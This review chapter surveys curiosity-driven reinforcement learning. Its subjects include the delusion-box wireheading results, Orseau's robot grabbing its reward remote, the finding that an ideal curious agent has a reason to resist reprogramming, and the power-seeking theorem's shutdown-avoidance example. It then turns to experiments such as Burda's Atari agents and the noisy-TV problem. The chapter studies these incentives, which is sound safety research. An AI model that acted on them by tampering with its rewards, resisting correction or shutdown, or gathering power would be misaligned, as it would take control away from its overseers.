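In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) summarize what has been proved about the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents. In any computable world without randomness, both agents' performance converges to the best possible by their own goals. In random worlds, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. The information-seeking agent learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI in general does not. Orseau and his co-authors also proved that the information-seeking agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

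Even a small error in the formula can keep the agent from learning. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that can choose between two actions, α and β, in a world that may end at any moment. Only α can reveal which of two possible worlds the agent is in, but it has a 10 percent chance of producing any observation. β has a 50 percent chance, and its observation is the same in both worlds. An entropy formula that doesn't correct for the chance of the world ending gives α a score of 0.432 and β a score of 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which world it is in.

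No computer could run either agent exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that a program could approximate nearly optimal versions. Its answers would eventually become correct, but nobody can know how long that would take. The ideal agent can tell randomness from ignorance because it compares the hypothesis "this is a fair coin" with every computable alternative. A brain-like learner has only one limited world model, so an encrypted message can look exactly like noise to it, even though a short program produced the message. The proof therefore shows that a curiosity reward need not favour noise, but this result does not extend to a learner that only approximates the right measure.

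### The delusion box

An agent in the real world can also interfere with its own senses. Orseau gives an example in *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning* (2013): if people reward and punish an intelligent robot by remote control, the robot should try to get hold of the remote control.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also sends the box a small program, which can change the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents would use the box to deceive themselves. They present their answers as "statements" with supporting "arguments", which they describe as less rigorous than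 theorems.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It does so as soon as it is sure enough that the box exists. If r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box, the required probability is at most

1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent starts to cheat by the time it is two-thirds sure.

The goal-seeking agent has to reach its goal once, and the value of success halves with every step of delay. But its goal is defined by what it observes, so it can use the box to show itself the observations that count as success. If the real goal would take ten steps and the fake only three, even a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough to make the fake worth trying. The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to show it something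 predictable. Both agents replace their view of the world with a fake one, while the reward-seeking agent only has to falsify the reward and can still see everything else.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to eliminate as many candidate programs as possible. Its score for a history h is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that still fit. Suppose eight equally weighted programs remain, with a total weight of 1. A real observation that eliminates six of them raises the score from −1 to −0.25. A picture the agent orders from the box fits all eight, so the score stays at −1. The agent therefore has a reason to look at the real world. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an agent that already knows how the world works and plans accordingly. They expect an agent that is still learning how the world works to behave similarly, but they claim only that it will not use the box consistently.

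The argument assumes that the agent can work out what its own program will display. A brain-like learner has limited computing power, so it could set the box to display the output of a good random-number generator, which it couldn't predict. If it were rewarded for prediction error, these fake observations would earn it a very high reward. The result therefore supports rewards based on information gain much more than it supports curiosity rewards in general.

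Goals other than knowledge can also discourage self-deception. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that wants a clean room would then gain nothing from a picture of one if it knew the picture came from the delusion box. Hibbard grants that this requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This alternative may be closer to a brain-like learner, which also rates predicted situations before it acts, though the brain-like learner's reward still comes from a signal that somebody could falsify.

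### Agents that can die or rewrite themselves

In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the world read and overwrite the agent's program. The agent can also choose its next program. The agent can now die, in the sense that a program that does not pursue the original goal may replace it.

A survival agent, by comparison, scores 1 for each step at which its program is unchanged. It benefits from knowing about dangers, but in some worlds it stops exploring for good. For example, a world might delete the agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restore it. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

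An ideal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent, at least in the simple case Ring and Orseau work through. The box already provides the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if it is replaced. The prediction-seeking agent behaves similarly, but it needs to watch for danger even though real observations cause prediction errors.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its program, because a replacement might stop making intelligent choices. But survival alone does not achieve its goal, since an agent can stay intact for a thousand years and learn nothing. Ring and Orseau say the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". They conclude that it may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed.

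This conclusion covers only whether the agent deceives itself, not what its experiments would do to anyone else. The same argument implies that an ideal curious agent has a reason to resist reprogramming, even though nobody gave it a survival drive.

Ring and Orseau store the agent's program inside the world but run it on an infinitely fast computer outside, whereas a brain-like learner's computation and memory would both be inside the world. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) shows that when the world can alter an agent's memory, the best behaviour in some environments has to be truly random. Their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) defines intelligence for an agent that the world itself computes, with limited time and space. Unlike their agent with the outside computer, a brain-like learner also has a value function that changes with ordinary experience,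 so it is less clear what it would try to preserve.

### Exploration that ends in destruction

A knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps if it can foresee them. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that a reward-seeking agent that explores enough to approach optimal behavior in any computable environment will, under an assumption about the environment it is actually in, be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

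Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their theorem concerns "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward in every computable world eventually matches the best that any strategy could achieve from the same position. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a pit still meets it if no strategy could get the agent out.

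The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that in the true world no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps getting into some recognisable situation where a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because any capable agent in the real world can harm itself.

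The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent presses a red button ten times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. A second world is identical except that the eleventh press brings maximal reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it never makes the eleventh press in the second world either. There it misses the best possible outcome at every opportunity, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press the button infinitely often.

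The same reasoning applies to every computable plan, including those that could destroy the agent. If each attempt at such a plan has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000. Over infinitely many attempts, the probability of survival is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only match the best possible reward on average over time.

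The theorem applies to reward-seeking agents that have to rule out every missed opportunity, however unlikely. Despite the paper's title, it does not apply to pure knowledge-seeking agents, although two of the agents Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore by temporarily acting as knowledge-seeking agents. The theorem is compatible with the 2013 result on traps because a pure knowledge-seeker does not have to test everything and can refuse an experiment that would probably end its learning.

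An agent that weighs the odds can also refuse to explore. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives nothing until some unknown date, and 1 from then on. There is a 50 percent chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worthwhile. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it never will has risen to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so an agent like AIXI stops trying. This avoids endless risks, though the agent may miss the higher reward.

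Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee holds beliefs about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it maximises reward according to its beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would.

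They tested the idea in a simulated grid of 100 squares with rewards and permanent traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor, BayesExp, Inq and a third exploring agent, and it handed over control in only about 7 percent of steps. However, the proof does not make Mentee safe in general, because Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. In a forum post about the work, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen advises against exploration because it "isn't safe."

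A brain-like learner would not meet the theorem's standard, because its lifetime is finite, its world model cannot represent every computable world, and its value function may rate an action so badly that the learner never tries that action again. The theorem therefore does not show that it is doomed. But it also lacks the unlimited foresight of the ideal knowledge-seeker, and it cannot learn about a fatal trap by falling into one. Even planning around traps may take too much computation. The forum post *computational complexity of rl with traps* notes that an efficient algorithm can approach ideal behaviour in worlds without traps, and poses the case with traps as an open problem.

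### The power-seeking theorem

None of these results shows that an agent would try to gain control over its surroundings. The best-known theorem about that is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It applies to a world with a finite number of states, such as the positions in a board game. The reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always acts to maximize the discounted total.

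Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever and has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

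The theorem compares actions that leave different options open. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus some extra ones, then most reward functions favour the action with more options. Suppose shutdown leads to one final state, staying on can lead to any of nine others, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. If the ten rewards are independent random numbers from the same range, shutdown is the best choice in one case out of ten. Many worlds in which an agent can be switched off have this structure. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the result to near-optimal agents.

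### Whether the theorem covers curiosity

Turner and colleagues remark that in Atari games, avoiding death helps an agent finish the game and satisfy its curiosity. That is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it, because in the theorem the reward for each state is fixed, while a count-based bonus for a room shrinks with every visit.

The obvious fix is to include the agent's whole history in the state, so that a room on the first visit and the same room on the hundredth are different states. The reward is then a function of the state again, but the theorem becomes much less informative. It assumes a finite number of states, and an agent with no limit on its lifetime has infinitely many possible histories. A fixed lifetime makes the number of histories finite, but that number need not depend on how rich the agent is. In a world without randomness where an agent always has four possible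 actions, it has 4²⁰ possible histories over twenty steps whether it is rich or poor, but only one if it is switched off. Counting histories therefore gives it a reason to stay on but not to get rich.

The word "most" is also a problem, because it now covers every possible way of assigning rewards to histories, including absurd ones such as a reward for turning left on every seventh step. A curiosity reward is one particular function with a known formula, and a result about most reward functions does not show what that one favours.

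With a simple count-based bonus and β = 1, an agent that stays in one place for 100 steps collects 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100, or about 18.6. If it divides those steps equally between ten places, it collects about 50.2, and if it visits a hundred different places, it collects 100. An ideal planner with this reward would therefore prefer to have access to more places, and would prefer not to be locked in or switched off. But the calculation doesn't show that the planner would take anything from anyone, and the incentive weakens as places become familiar.

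### The critics

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, criticises the theorems for making narrow assumptions about goals. They assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards that are separable in time, so the reward at one moment does not depend on what happened at another. A curiosity reward breaks this condition. Tarsney still sees some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, and thinks the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

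The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would actually pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument that AI could bring about a catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger, and Thorstad argues that the theorem does not establish it. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law.

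That example is less reassuring for a machine without social drives, which might lack those scruples. The same applies to Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds when Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which a machine that learns from scratch would not have at the start. Thorstad's point about degree is harder to answer. A curious agent may want a better microscope or a larger laboratory without wanting control of the planet, and the theorem does not measure how far the wish for more options would go.

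Even if the theorem covered curiosity perfectly, a gap would remain between reward and behaviour. Turner and colleagues describe the behaviour that collects the most reward, but a brain-like learner chooses its plans with a learned value function, which may rate highly only the kinds of things that were rewarding in the past. After years of curiosity rewards, the learner might value novelty itself, or it might value particular things such as microscopes, number puzzles or busy streets. Each of these values would give it a different reason to seek power, and some might give it hardly any reason.

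## What artificial agents do when curiosity is their only reward

Researchers have trained robots and game-playing agents whose only rewards were for novelty, surprise or learning. Many of these agents acquired skills that nobody had rewarded, and some learned to stay alive. Most of them also had a learned value function, which the theorems about ideal agents leave out.

### Fifty-four worlds without a score

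In the largest of these experiments, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two tasks for simulated robots, and two mazes. Each agent saw the screen and received a reward based on prediction error. The researchers recorded the game score to measure progress but did not use it in training.

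Burda and colleagues also removed a less obvious clue to the task, the signal that a game has ended. Training software normally sends the agent this signal, after which it can collect no more reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that got +1 for every step it stayed alive would score well without any curiosity. The researchers therefore let rewards continue past the end of each game. An agent that lost its last life returned to the start, and its value function still included the rewards expected from there.

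The researchers compared four ways of summarising the screen for the agents to predict. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. With the encoder from the 2017 design by Pathak and colleagues, which keeps whatever reveals the agent's own actions, curious agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. With an encoder whose random weights never changed, they did so in 70 percent. An encoder that learned to compress and rebuild each image did no better than these two and was less stable.

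Random play is easy to beat, and the curious agents' results varied widely between games. In some games, they scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In others, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play, either because the score had little to do with exploring or because they explored inefficiently.

In Breakout, an agent driven only by curiosity can still score points. Each hit removes a brick, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict. The agent hits the ball to see new patterns and scores points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues attribute this partly to game designers, who are good at arranging games so that players must make progress to see new things. Warehouses and power grids have no such designer, so curiosity may lead to useful work much less reliably there.

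In Super Mario Bros., the agents did better when the researchers ran 2,048 games in parallel instead of 128, discovering 11 levels, finding secret rooms and defeating bosses. Practising on the first level gave an agent a head start on the second with either encoder. On the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, that practice helped only with the learned encoder.

The simulated robots developed recognisable skills. One learned to strike two balls with a paddle, and a four-legged "ant" began to move in a way that resembled walking. In Pong, Burda and colleagues put curious players on both sides. The score was meaningless in this set-up, so they measured how long each game lasted. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game software could handle. The software began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding to the controls, and the agents' play broke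 down. Neither player was rewarded for the other's success, although the long rallies look like cooperation. Each player probably kept the ball in play because a miss led back to a familiar serve.

### Survival as a by-product

None of these agents received a reward for surviving or a penalty for dying. They avoided death because it sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Knight (2017) reported in *Curiosity May Be Vital for Truly Smart AI* that an earlier Mario agent, built by Pathak and colleagues, also learned to avoid getting killed, because death left it less able to explore.

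The incentive to avoid dying can be strong. Suppose an agent has reached the edge of familiar territory and expects a curiosity reward of 1 at every step from now on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, those rewards are worth 100 in total. If it dies, it must go through 100 steps in familiar rooms, with a reward of 0.1 per step, before it is back at the edge. That future is worth about 43, so dying lowers the agent's expected return by about 57, or more than half. Dying would not lower the return if the start were as interesting as the edge.

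A second experiment in 2018 directly varied the consequences of death. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation as the only reward. The first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles. The agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run reached 21. They also scored points, because they had to pick up keys to open doors and see what was behind them. In four out of five runs, the best game reached 6,700 points, while the average for human players is 4,753. But the scores did not stay high, because once an agent had handled an object often enough, it had no reason to handle it again.

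The agents found fewer rooms when their rewards stopped at the end of each game. Burda and colleagues explain this with an imaginary player, Alice, who suspects that a tricky manoeuvre would take her to a secret room. She tries it, because failing would only mean replaying the opening, which is dull but bearable. If losing meant she could never enjoy anything again, she would be far more cautious. In the calculation above, the loss from dying would rise from 57 to the full 100.

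Destruction would permanently end a real machine's rewards, so the cautious version is the better guide to a brain-like learner. A machine that expected its owners to restart it from a recent copy would be an exception, because it would have only about as much to lose as Alice.

Curiosity can also attract an agent to danger. Burda and colleagues saw this in agents that received the game score as well as the curiosity reward. Once such an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept playing with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game. They suggest that dangerous positions are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and keep looking new.

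These agents learned to stay alive where dying led to nothing new, but they kept taking risks where the risky option was the most novel one left, so they did not learn a general aversion to risk. A record of one game supports this. The curiosity reward jumped when the agent picked up an object or got past a difficult obstacle, but also when it narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life.

### A robot that moved from one interest to the next

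A game partly determines the order in which a player meets new things. A decade earlier, *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) tested whether a learner could produce an order of its own. The researchers put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could knock. The robot could turn its head, bite while crouching, and swing a leg, but it could not walk. It could sense only whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. Its only reward was learning progress.

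At first the robot acted at random and rarely hit or bit anything. Then it stopped using its mouth and leg and only looked around. Next it bit in all directions for a while, mostly at nothing, and then for a while it swung its leg in all directions. After that it concentrated on looking around one of the toys and learned how the toy entered and left its view. Finally it began to bite the toy it could bite, and later to knock the toy it could knock.

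The sequence ran from simple to complex. Looking has two settings, the horizontal and vertical angles of the head. Biting adds the depth of the crouch, and swinging the leg adds an angle and a strength. The stages came from the learning-progress reward alone, and nobody programmed them. When Oudeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment, the details differed but the stages seemed to follow similar patterns. To study those patterns statistically, they built a simulation and ran the experiment in it 200 times.

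In a simpler test, a simulated robot could emit sounds in three ranges. The effects were easy to predict in one range, impossible to predict in another, and dependent on the robot's movements in the last. The robot mastered the easy range first. After about 3,000 actions, it switched to the range that depended on its movements, where it still had something to learn, and spent 85 percent of its time there. On average over 100 runs, it learned the effects in that range about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

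The same reward can lead a robot to interact with others. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) placed a robot among objects, only some of which communicated. The robot started with activities that involved no communication and later concentrated on vocal exchanges, although it had no drive to communicate. Oudeyer and Kaplan offer the experiment as a "tool for thought" about how children might come to language through play. A partner that answers produces effects the robot can learn, and the robot's reward would be the same if that partner were a machine.

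### Watching things that move like animals

In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) tested whether a curious agent can learn to pick out living things by their movements alone. They put the agent in the middle of a virtual room, surrounded by plain spheres. The agent could only stay still or turn left or right by one of four angles. Some spheres stayed still, some moved back and forth, and some wandered at random. Others behaved like animals. They chased one another, visited objects in turn, copied another sphere's path, or played peekaboo by hiding when the agent stared at them.

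The best agent received a reward for learning progress, which the software calculated as the difference between the error of the agent's current world model and the error of a blend of the model's older versions. This agent soon turned towards the animal-like spheres and watched them much more than the others. Its attention then declined as it learned to predict them. The agent had no built-in preference for living things. It watched these spheres because their movements were complicated but followed rules, which gave it the most to learn.

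Other rewards worked less well. Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of each agent's world model after training, relative to an agent that turned at random. They tested eight animal-like behaviours, using a mixed room and a noisy room in which three of the four displays moved at random.

| Reward | Accuracy in the mixed room (random turning = 1) | Accuracy in the noisy room (random turning = 1) | Behaviours for which the agent fixated on noise |
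|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, compared with a blend of older models | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Learning progress, compared with the previous model | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

When the reward came from comparing the world model with the version immediately before it, the agent was not drawn to noise, but in seven out of eight cases it showed no clear preference for anything. The two versions were so similar that the reward provided little information.

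The agent's task was easier than a robot's would be, because the software gave the agent the exact position of every sphere in view and specified in advance which spheres affected one another. The performance graphs also use only the best five of ten runs. In a pilot study, twelve adults also looked most at robot balls that moved like animals, but Kim and colleagues say the study was too small to show which reward describes people best.

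A progress reward could make a brain-like learner attend closely to people without any social drive, but its attention would fade once it stopped learning from them. It would run out of things to learn from people much more slowly than from a sphere that plays peekaboo. The experiment covers only attention, since the agent could not help or harm what it watched.

### How closely curious agents resemble human players

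Curiosity rewards may also describe some of what people do when they play. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, trained up to seven agents on each of three Atari games and Minecraft, for a total of 26 combinations of agent and game and about 2.1 billion steps of play. Some agents had a task reward, some a curiosity reward, and some both, while one acted at random and one did nothing. The researchers shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness to count how many different screens an agent had seen. They calculated the possible rewards from the recordings.

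One study measured an agent's similarity to people as the number of distinct screens that both had seen, divided by the number that either had seen. Input entropy, which is high when an agent sees many different screens about equally often, had a correlation of 0.89 with this similarity. The correlation was 0.79 for information gain, 0.66 for empowerment and 0.67 for the task reward. On this evidence, varied experience is a better indicator of human-like play than a high score.

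The absolute overlap between agents and people was small. In Breakout, where it was largest, the most human-like agents shared only 3.5 percent of the combined screens with people. In Montezuma's Revenge the best figure was 1.2 percent. Part of the reason is that each Atari agent played for 100 million frames, against about 250,000 frames of human play per game. Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the human players had received. The agent that did nothing got the lowest scores on every measure, which probably raises all the correlations.

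A measure that matches human play well is not necessarily a safe reward. In Minecraft, the agent acting at random had the highest input entropy, probably because swinging the camera produces many different images. An agent trained to maximise input entropy might do little besides swing the camera.

The choice of curiosity reward made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent rewarded only through random network distillation earned 0.22 points per step, while one rewarded only for prediction error earned none. An agent with only the task reward earned 0.0003, so random network distillation alone earned about 700 times as much. An agent with both the task reward and random network distillation earned 4.24.

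### Why no single reward wins

In 2025, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, asked more systematically which reward works best in which kind of world. They generated small worlds, typically with 100 places joined by corridors and rooms. Some worlds contained a "sink", a room that is easy to enter and hard to leave, some a "source", with exits to many distant places, and some a room where actions had random results. Unlike most game-playing agents, these agents planned. Each kept a perfect record of its experience and used it to estimate where every action would lead before choosing one.

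The six rewards included novelty, surprise, information gain and a simple form of empowerment. Across 135 classes of worlds, information gain was generally best for discovering every place and building an accurate world model, while novelty was best for visiting all places evenly. The layout could reverse this ranking. An agent rewarded for novelty headed for places it had seldom seen and did not test every exit. This worked very well in a long corridor with many routes back to a sink, but made the agent miss whole branches in a world that branched like a tree.

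Gruaz and colleagues then paid their agents for a mixture:

i = α · information gain + (1 − α) · novelty

When α was 0.5 or 0.75, agents with mixed rewards almost always matched the best single-reward agent on each of the three goals. The mixture also helped agents find a hidden prize. Information gain worked best when the prize was present from the start or when the researchers announced its position later. Novelty worked best when the prize appeared late and without warning, because the agent was still checking old places.

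Once the agents had learned their world, the surprise-seeking agent spent much of its time in the room with random results. The agent rewarded for information gain had nothing left to learn, so it valued all actions equally and moved at random. The novelty-seeking agent kept patrolling. Its reward for a place was −ln p, where p is the share of its visits that it had made there. Because this reward depends on the share of visits rather than their number, it doesn't run out as visits add up, unlike a count-based bonus. An agent that visits 100 places evenly earns an average of ln 100, or 4.6, per step, while one that visits only ten places evenly earns ln 10, or 2.3.

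The effect of rewarding an agent for empowerment, or control, depended on whether it knew its environment. Without a complete map, the agent explored badly. It could not predict what its actions would do in an unknown place, so the place seemed to offer little control, and the agent stayed where it was, usually in the sink. Once Gruaz and colleagues gave it a complete map, it spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options.

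For a brain-like learner, these differences could matter more than the decision to make it curious. In a world it fully understood, one formula would leave it with no particular aim, another would keep it revisiting places it already knew, and a third would draw it to outcomes that depend on chance. A machine whose owners restricted it to a single building or subject could well run out of things to learn there, though no machine will soon do so in the real world as a whole.

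### Exploration without a curiosity reward

Another result from 2025 makes curiosity look less necessary. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that receives no reward of any kind, only a description of one goal. The goal might be a far corner of a maze or the solved form of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Earlier work had shown that such agents explore well and learn to manipulate objects before ever reaching the goal, but the reason was unknown.

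The agent learns to represent each situation as a list of numbers, so that situations which follow one another get similar lists. It then heads for whatever looks most like the goal. At first, everything does. When the agent searches an area without finding the goal, that area comes to look less like the goal, and the agent goes elsewhere. Once it reaches the goal, the situations along its route come to look more like the goal, so it stops exploring and repeats the route. Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced this behavior in a table-based version with no neural network, and they used the same mechanism in early tests to make exploration safer.

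This is a third way around the starting problem, besides frequent task rewards and human data. The search also stops when the agent finds what it was looking for. But somebody has to specify the goal, and builders who want a machine to learn about nearly everything cannot easily describe that goal as a single situation.

### Curiosity as a small extra

Most working systems combine curiosity with a task reward and give the task far more weight. In the 2018 study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues tested agents in a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. In five Atari games where points are rare, the researchers multiplied the curiosity reward by 0.01 and left the score at full weight. Even this small addition improved the results in four of the five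 games.

The bonus usually shrinks further during training, but while it lasts, it can determine whether the agent ever finds the task reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on both the game score and the random network distillation bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without the bonus.

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Large Language Models*, or *CDE* (2025), applies the same idea to language models, in the stage of training where they learn from rewards. It cites random network distillation and a method for aligning language models through count-based exploration, among other works. A language model starts with human knowledge, so curiosity is used more narrowly, to get the model to try more varied answers.

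In *MAGELLAN* (2025), an agent built on a language model decides what to practise by estimating its learning progress, or how fast it is improving, on each of a large number of goals written in words. It learns which goals are related in meaning, so it can use its progress on one to estimate its progress on others. Earlier methods either could not handle so many goals or relied on experts to sort them into categories. With this method, the agent mastered every goal in a large collection.

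In both cases the designers still define success, and curiosity only affects how the system achieves it, so these systems are weak evidence about a machine driven mainly by curiosity. But a small curiosity bonus can become the main reward by default. The agent that jumped over skulls also had a task reward, and its odd behaviour began when it had collected all the points it knew how to get.

### From small agents to a capable planner

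The game-playing agents learned to avoid death by dying repeatedly in many copies of a game at once, with each death slightly adjusting their value functions. They did not need to understand what death was, and their caution is evidence of habits learned from experience. A brain-like learner with a good world model might foresee that destruction would end its discoveries and avoid it the first time. But it might not if its value function had never learned to rate such plans badly. A game in which the player always comes back can't show which would happen.

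These agents were also poor at long-range planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get through two final doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut to save keys for the final two. The agents of Burda and colleagues rarely did this, because opening a door brought an immediate reward, while saving a key brought none until much later. The researchers concluded that their method could handle short-term choices but not decisions coordinated over a long time. Saving keys is a very small example of holding on to a resource, so the agents' failure to do it is weak evidence about a machine that can plan for months.

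The agents could also be curious about only a narrow range of things. Brenden Lake, a New York University researcher who models human thinking, told Knight that the 2017 Mario agent had "a very egocentric form of curiosity", because it was interested only in things related to its own actions. People also want to know about distant stars and dead languages. A machine with a world model as broad as a person's could have interests that no Atari agent could, and might therefore want instruments, data or access that no Atari game contains.

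These agents also could not copy themselves, edit their reward functions or take something a person needed, so it is not reassuring that they never did. Their behaviour affected something beyond the game only once, in Pong, when they broke the software by accident and were left with a flickering screen that they could not play on.

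## Getting stuck on noise: the noisy-TV problem

The noisy-TV problem is the tendency of some curious agents to stay with a source of randomness because it never becomes predictable. The usual example is a television showing static, where nobody can predict the next frame. An agent rewarded for prediction errors gets as much reward from the millionth frame as from the first, though it learns nothing from either. A brain-like learner with this fault would be useless for most purposes, so its builders would notice and try to correct it. Several corrections exist, and each changes what the learner is rewarded for.

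### From white noise to a television

Soon after proposing the prediction-error reward, Jürgen Schmidhuber warned in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) that in a partly random world the learner would concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable". He therefore rewarded improvement in prediction instead. He tested this design in a world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The error in predicting the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

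His later papers give simpler illustrations. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of a screen full of white noise, which is highly unpredictable but uninteresting. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a world where every red box contains a new, easily learned geometric pattern and every blue box contains white noise. A learner rewarded for progress needs to discover only one rule, which is to open the next unopened red box.

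In 2018, Burda and colleagues added a television to their nine-room maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although in long enough runs some agents still learned to collect the reward in the last room every time. The researchers had not seen the problem in any of their games, and built this test to show that it could happen. Unlike an agent driven by curiosity alone, their agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the television.

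### A screen that flips coins

Suppose a screen shows a new fair coin flip at every look, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best forecast is always 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time. If the machine is rewarded for prediction error, a thousand looks earn it 250. A puzzle whose error starts at 0.8 and halves with each attempt earns it 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + …, or 1.6 in all. The third attempt earns only 0.2, so from then on the screen gives more reward than the puzzle.

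The screen's appeal also depends on how far the learner is from new puzzles. If new puzzles stood side by side, the learner could ignore the screen and earn 0.8 per step by trying each puzzle once. If it had to cross three familiar squares to reach each one, earning nothing on the way, it could average at most 0.24 per step, slightly less than it would earn from the screen. Noise therefore attracts a learner most when it has already explored everything nearby.

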